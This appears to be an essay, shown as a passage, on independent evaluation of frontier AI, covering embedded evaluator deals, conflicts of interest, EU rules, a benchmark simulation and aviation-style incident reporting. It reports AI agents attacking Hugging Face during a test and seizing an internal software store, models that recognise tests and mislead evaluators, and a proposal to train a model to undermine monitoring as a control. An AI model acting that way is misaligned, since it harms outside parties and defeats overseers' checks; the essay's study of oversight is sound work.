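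Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, which favours flexible rules for particular applications over strict approval of models. The FDA reached a similar position without that interest. Microsoft also recommends testing models as well as the systems that companies build on them. Nanoscience offers little help with testing models, because titanium dioxide does nothing until someone puts it in a product, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was any application to review.

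### A test of how a bank would cope

A bank stress test assesses whether a bank would survive one particular disaster. In 2009, for example, US supervisors described a recession worse than forecasters expected and had the 19 largest banks estimate their losses. After checking the estimates, the supervisors told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion.

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion and has $11 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a third. Supervisors estimate that borrowers would fail to repay $8 billion and that the bank would earn $3 billion from its other business. Its capital would fall to $6 billion, or 6% of the original loans, so the bank would pass if the minimum were 4.5%.

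AI companies could test their own responses in a similar way. An evaluator might announce a scenario in which an agent has taken administrator control of an internal server at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, then record how long staff take to notice and who has the authority to stop the run. OpenAI faced a real case like this in the summer of 2026, when staff let a run continue after an alarm. A drill might have exposed the problem earlier and more safely.

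A stress test for AI agents would still be only a drill. Bank supervisors can calculate losses because they have decades of data on unpaid loans, all measured in money, and nobody has comparable data on AI agents. A stress test also covers only the disasters its designers thought of. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates, so even if Silicon Valley Bank had been tested, the scenario would not have revealed the weakness that destroyed it a year later, after rates had risen.

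### Who gets in

An outsider who wants to run such a drill has to know the company's procedures, and until recently most outside evaluators saw only a model. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5's abilities in areas ranging from hacking to planning laboratory work. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often had limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

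The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for letting independent evaluators in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company operates, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere it uses the model.

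In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began work on those terms in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes assessments by four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

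| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models and safety practices | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
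| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the non-profit laboratory's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can see their unedited reasoning. It also gets selected evaluations and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

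Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its caution is understandable because it has many trade secrets to protect. But an employee with bad news may not want OpenAI in the conversation, and Von Arx says employees tell outside evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked.

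Researchers whom companies have not invited find it harder to evaluate models. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, notes that many companies block certain requests and limit their models in ways that stop researchers from finding safety problems.

### Who pays

Under the Common Criteria, makers pay the laboratories that certify their products. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

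Independent evaluators still need funding, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, traces much of it to billionaires with ties to the AI industry and to those billionaires' foundations. He also examines AEF-1, an independence standard that evaluators wrote for themselves and that Transluce will use to report its working conditions. The standard covers whether staff work for the developer during the evaluation, but not whether they recently worked there or have an offer to start soon. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

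METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the discussions itself, so readers could learn about them, but not from the checklist. Goodfire, which will examine OpenAI's models, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

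Bak-Coleman calls these evaluations "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He documents conflicts of interest but doesn't show that any of them changed a result. A few more questions on the disclosure form would close most of the gaps. The exception is future access. As long as the company chooses its evaluators, one that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosure doesn't remove that reason.

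### What evaluators may publish

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce may then say publicly whether the removals affected its conclusions. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bar OpenAI from requesting a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

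Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a more serious restriction. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so under these terms the public could not have learned what that model did.

METR has negotiated such limits with several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. They received private reports and approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. When a report can list the requests a company refused, readers can see where to be suspicious.

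*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers accept such delays, although a model may take longer to fix than a web page.

### What governments ask for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance that a new evaluator could use, and much of it would improve outside evaluations immediately. The Network advises evaluators to agree on their experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they get the model, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. It also advises them to keep complete records and check automatic graders against human judgements.

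But the guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, AI agents, what models tend to do, and how to interpret results. It therefore doesn't cover most of the work of METR, Apollo and Transluce. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced the guidance, says the network will turn to agents next.

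European law has more force. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need permission before they release a model, so the Commission acts more like an agency that recalls cars than one that certifies aircraft.

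A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. It requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility. The original FrontierMath, with its many faulty problems, would have had trouble showing internal validity. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not define the word. A company could argue that six weeks with a few models is enough.

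### Secret questions in a simulated market

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer who sees the questions can train a model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore call for arrangements that protect both sides. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated the market around benchmarks and found that secret questions were not always an improvement in their simulation.

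The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 monthly rounds, the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the other actors respond to scores and incidents. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders. In others, fixed rules do. Each company's model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of them:

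score = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the model's level of ability i and wᵢ is the weight the benchmark gives to it. Customer satisfaction is a similar sum, weighted by what customers need. The researchers tracked the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best.

When all 13 benchmarks switched from public to secret questions, the gap shrank on 10 but widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. This happened in all ten runs with language models. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13.

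Keeping test questions secret can make a score more misleading, as a simplified version of the clinical benchmark shows. Suppose the public questions give a weight of 0.65 to knowledge and 0.35 to reasoning. A model with 50 points in knowledge and 80 in reasoning then scores 60.5. If the secret questions happen to weight the two abilities equally, the same model scores 65. It is no more useful to a doctor, so the secret questions overstate its usefulness by 4.5 points more than the public ones do.

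The result depends on the assumption that secret questions measure a slightly different mix of abilities. When the researchers gave both sets the same weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. They also chose the weights themselves and did not test whether any real benchmark behaves this way. With only safety-minded customers, four of the 13 benchmarks would have switched between shrinking and widening. In the runs with fixed rules, the change in scoring explained 93 to 96% of the effect, so the simulation shows little about how companies would react to secrecy. It does suggest drawing the public and secret questions at random from one pool as a sensible precaution.

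Dave and colleagues did not fully test any other intervention. They ran a small comparison in which the evaluator charged companies for submissions, and market concentration moved in opposite directions depending on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions. They describe how the simulation could test audits and compulsory disclosure, but did not run those tests. They present their findings as hypotheses, and policymakers should not read them as forecasts.

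### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Embedded evaluators see one company for a few weeks or months, whereas aviation also learns from people who work in it every day. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

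The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

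Reporting is compulsory for the most serious events. US airlines must immediately notify accident investigators of accidents and certain other events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. European law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers to report a longer list of events within 72 hours. It also forbids employers to punish them for honest mistakes they report, though not for gross negligence.

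An AI counterpart would first need a list of reportable events that includes near misses. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI's agents controlled an internal software store but had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. A report that reached other developers that day might have led them to check their own tests. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's public disclosure. The European code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that these deadlines did not cover an incident involving a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed in September.

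The scheme would also need someone other than the regulator to receive the reports. The European Commission can fine developers, so it is in the same position as the US aviation regulator in 1975. Employees would need protection as well. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies.

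AI developers can keep a complete transcript of what an agent did and wrote, which is one advantage they have over airlines. They would have to remove working attacks before sharing a transcript. As with databases of medical device injuries, the number of reports would not show how common a problem is unless companies also reported how many agents they ran.

### Authority before validity

An independent institution can make a weak test look stronger than it is. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that companies that sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations, and that the same evaluations serve as marketing, a form of governance, and evidence for or against regulation. An outside evaluator's name on the report makes it more useful for all these purposes, even if the test does not measure what it is supposed to. Infineon's security chip, for example, had Common Criteria certificates for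 years despite a flaw.

Better access would not solve this problem, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies. A team with an employee's access and no conflict of interest still learns little from a saturated benchmark, and a model that recognises tests can mislead independent evaluators as easily as those paid by the developer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that people were questioning both the science and the independence of the field as the companies expanded their programmes.

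In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim replies that ignoring evaluations is as much of a mistake as trusting them, because people who ignore them have kept underestimating AI. Improving the tests also requires data on how models behave in training and in use, and outsiders have obtained data that companies had little reason to volunteer. METR's count of the agents in the Hugging Face attack is one example. Another is its November report on how much Anthropic speeds up its research with AI. An evaluator involved in that report had a conflict of interest, being in job talks with Anthropic, but NPR says the report still prompted calls for new regulation.

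The reply is convincing only to the extent that evaluators can publish what they find. If only the company and a board committee see the data, outside researchers cannot use them to improve the tests, yet the company can still say that it gave independent experts access. The ban on publishing results about internal models is therefore harder to defend than the removal of trade secrets.

Evaluators could also show how well their methods work by using the kind of positive control Kaur recommends for red teams. OpenAI could train a copy of a model to undermine its monitoring, mix it in with ordinary copies, and see whether Apollo's six-person team finds it. Without such a trial, readers know only that a capable team looked for four months under OpenAI's conditions and found nothing it could publish.
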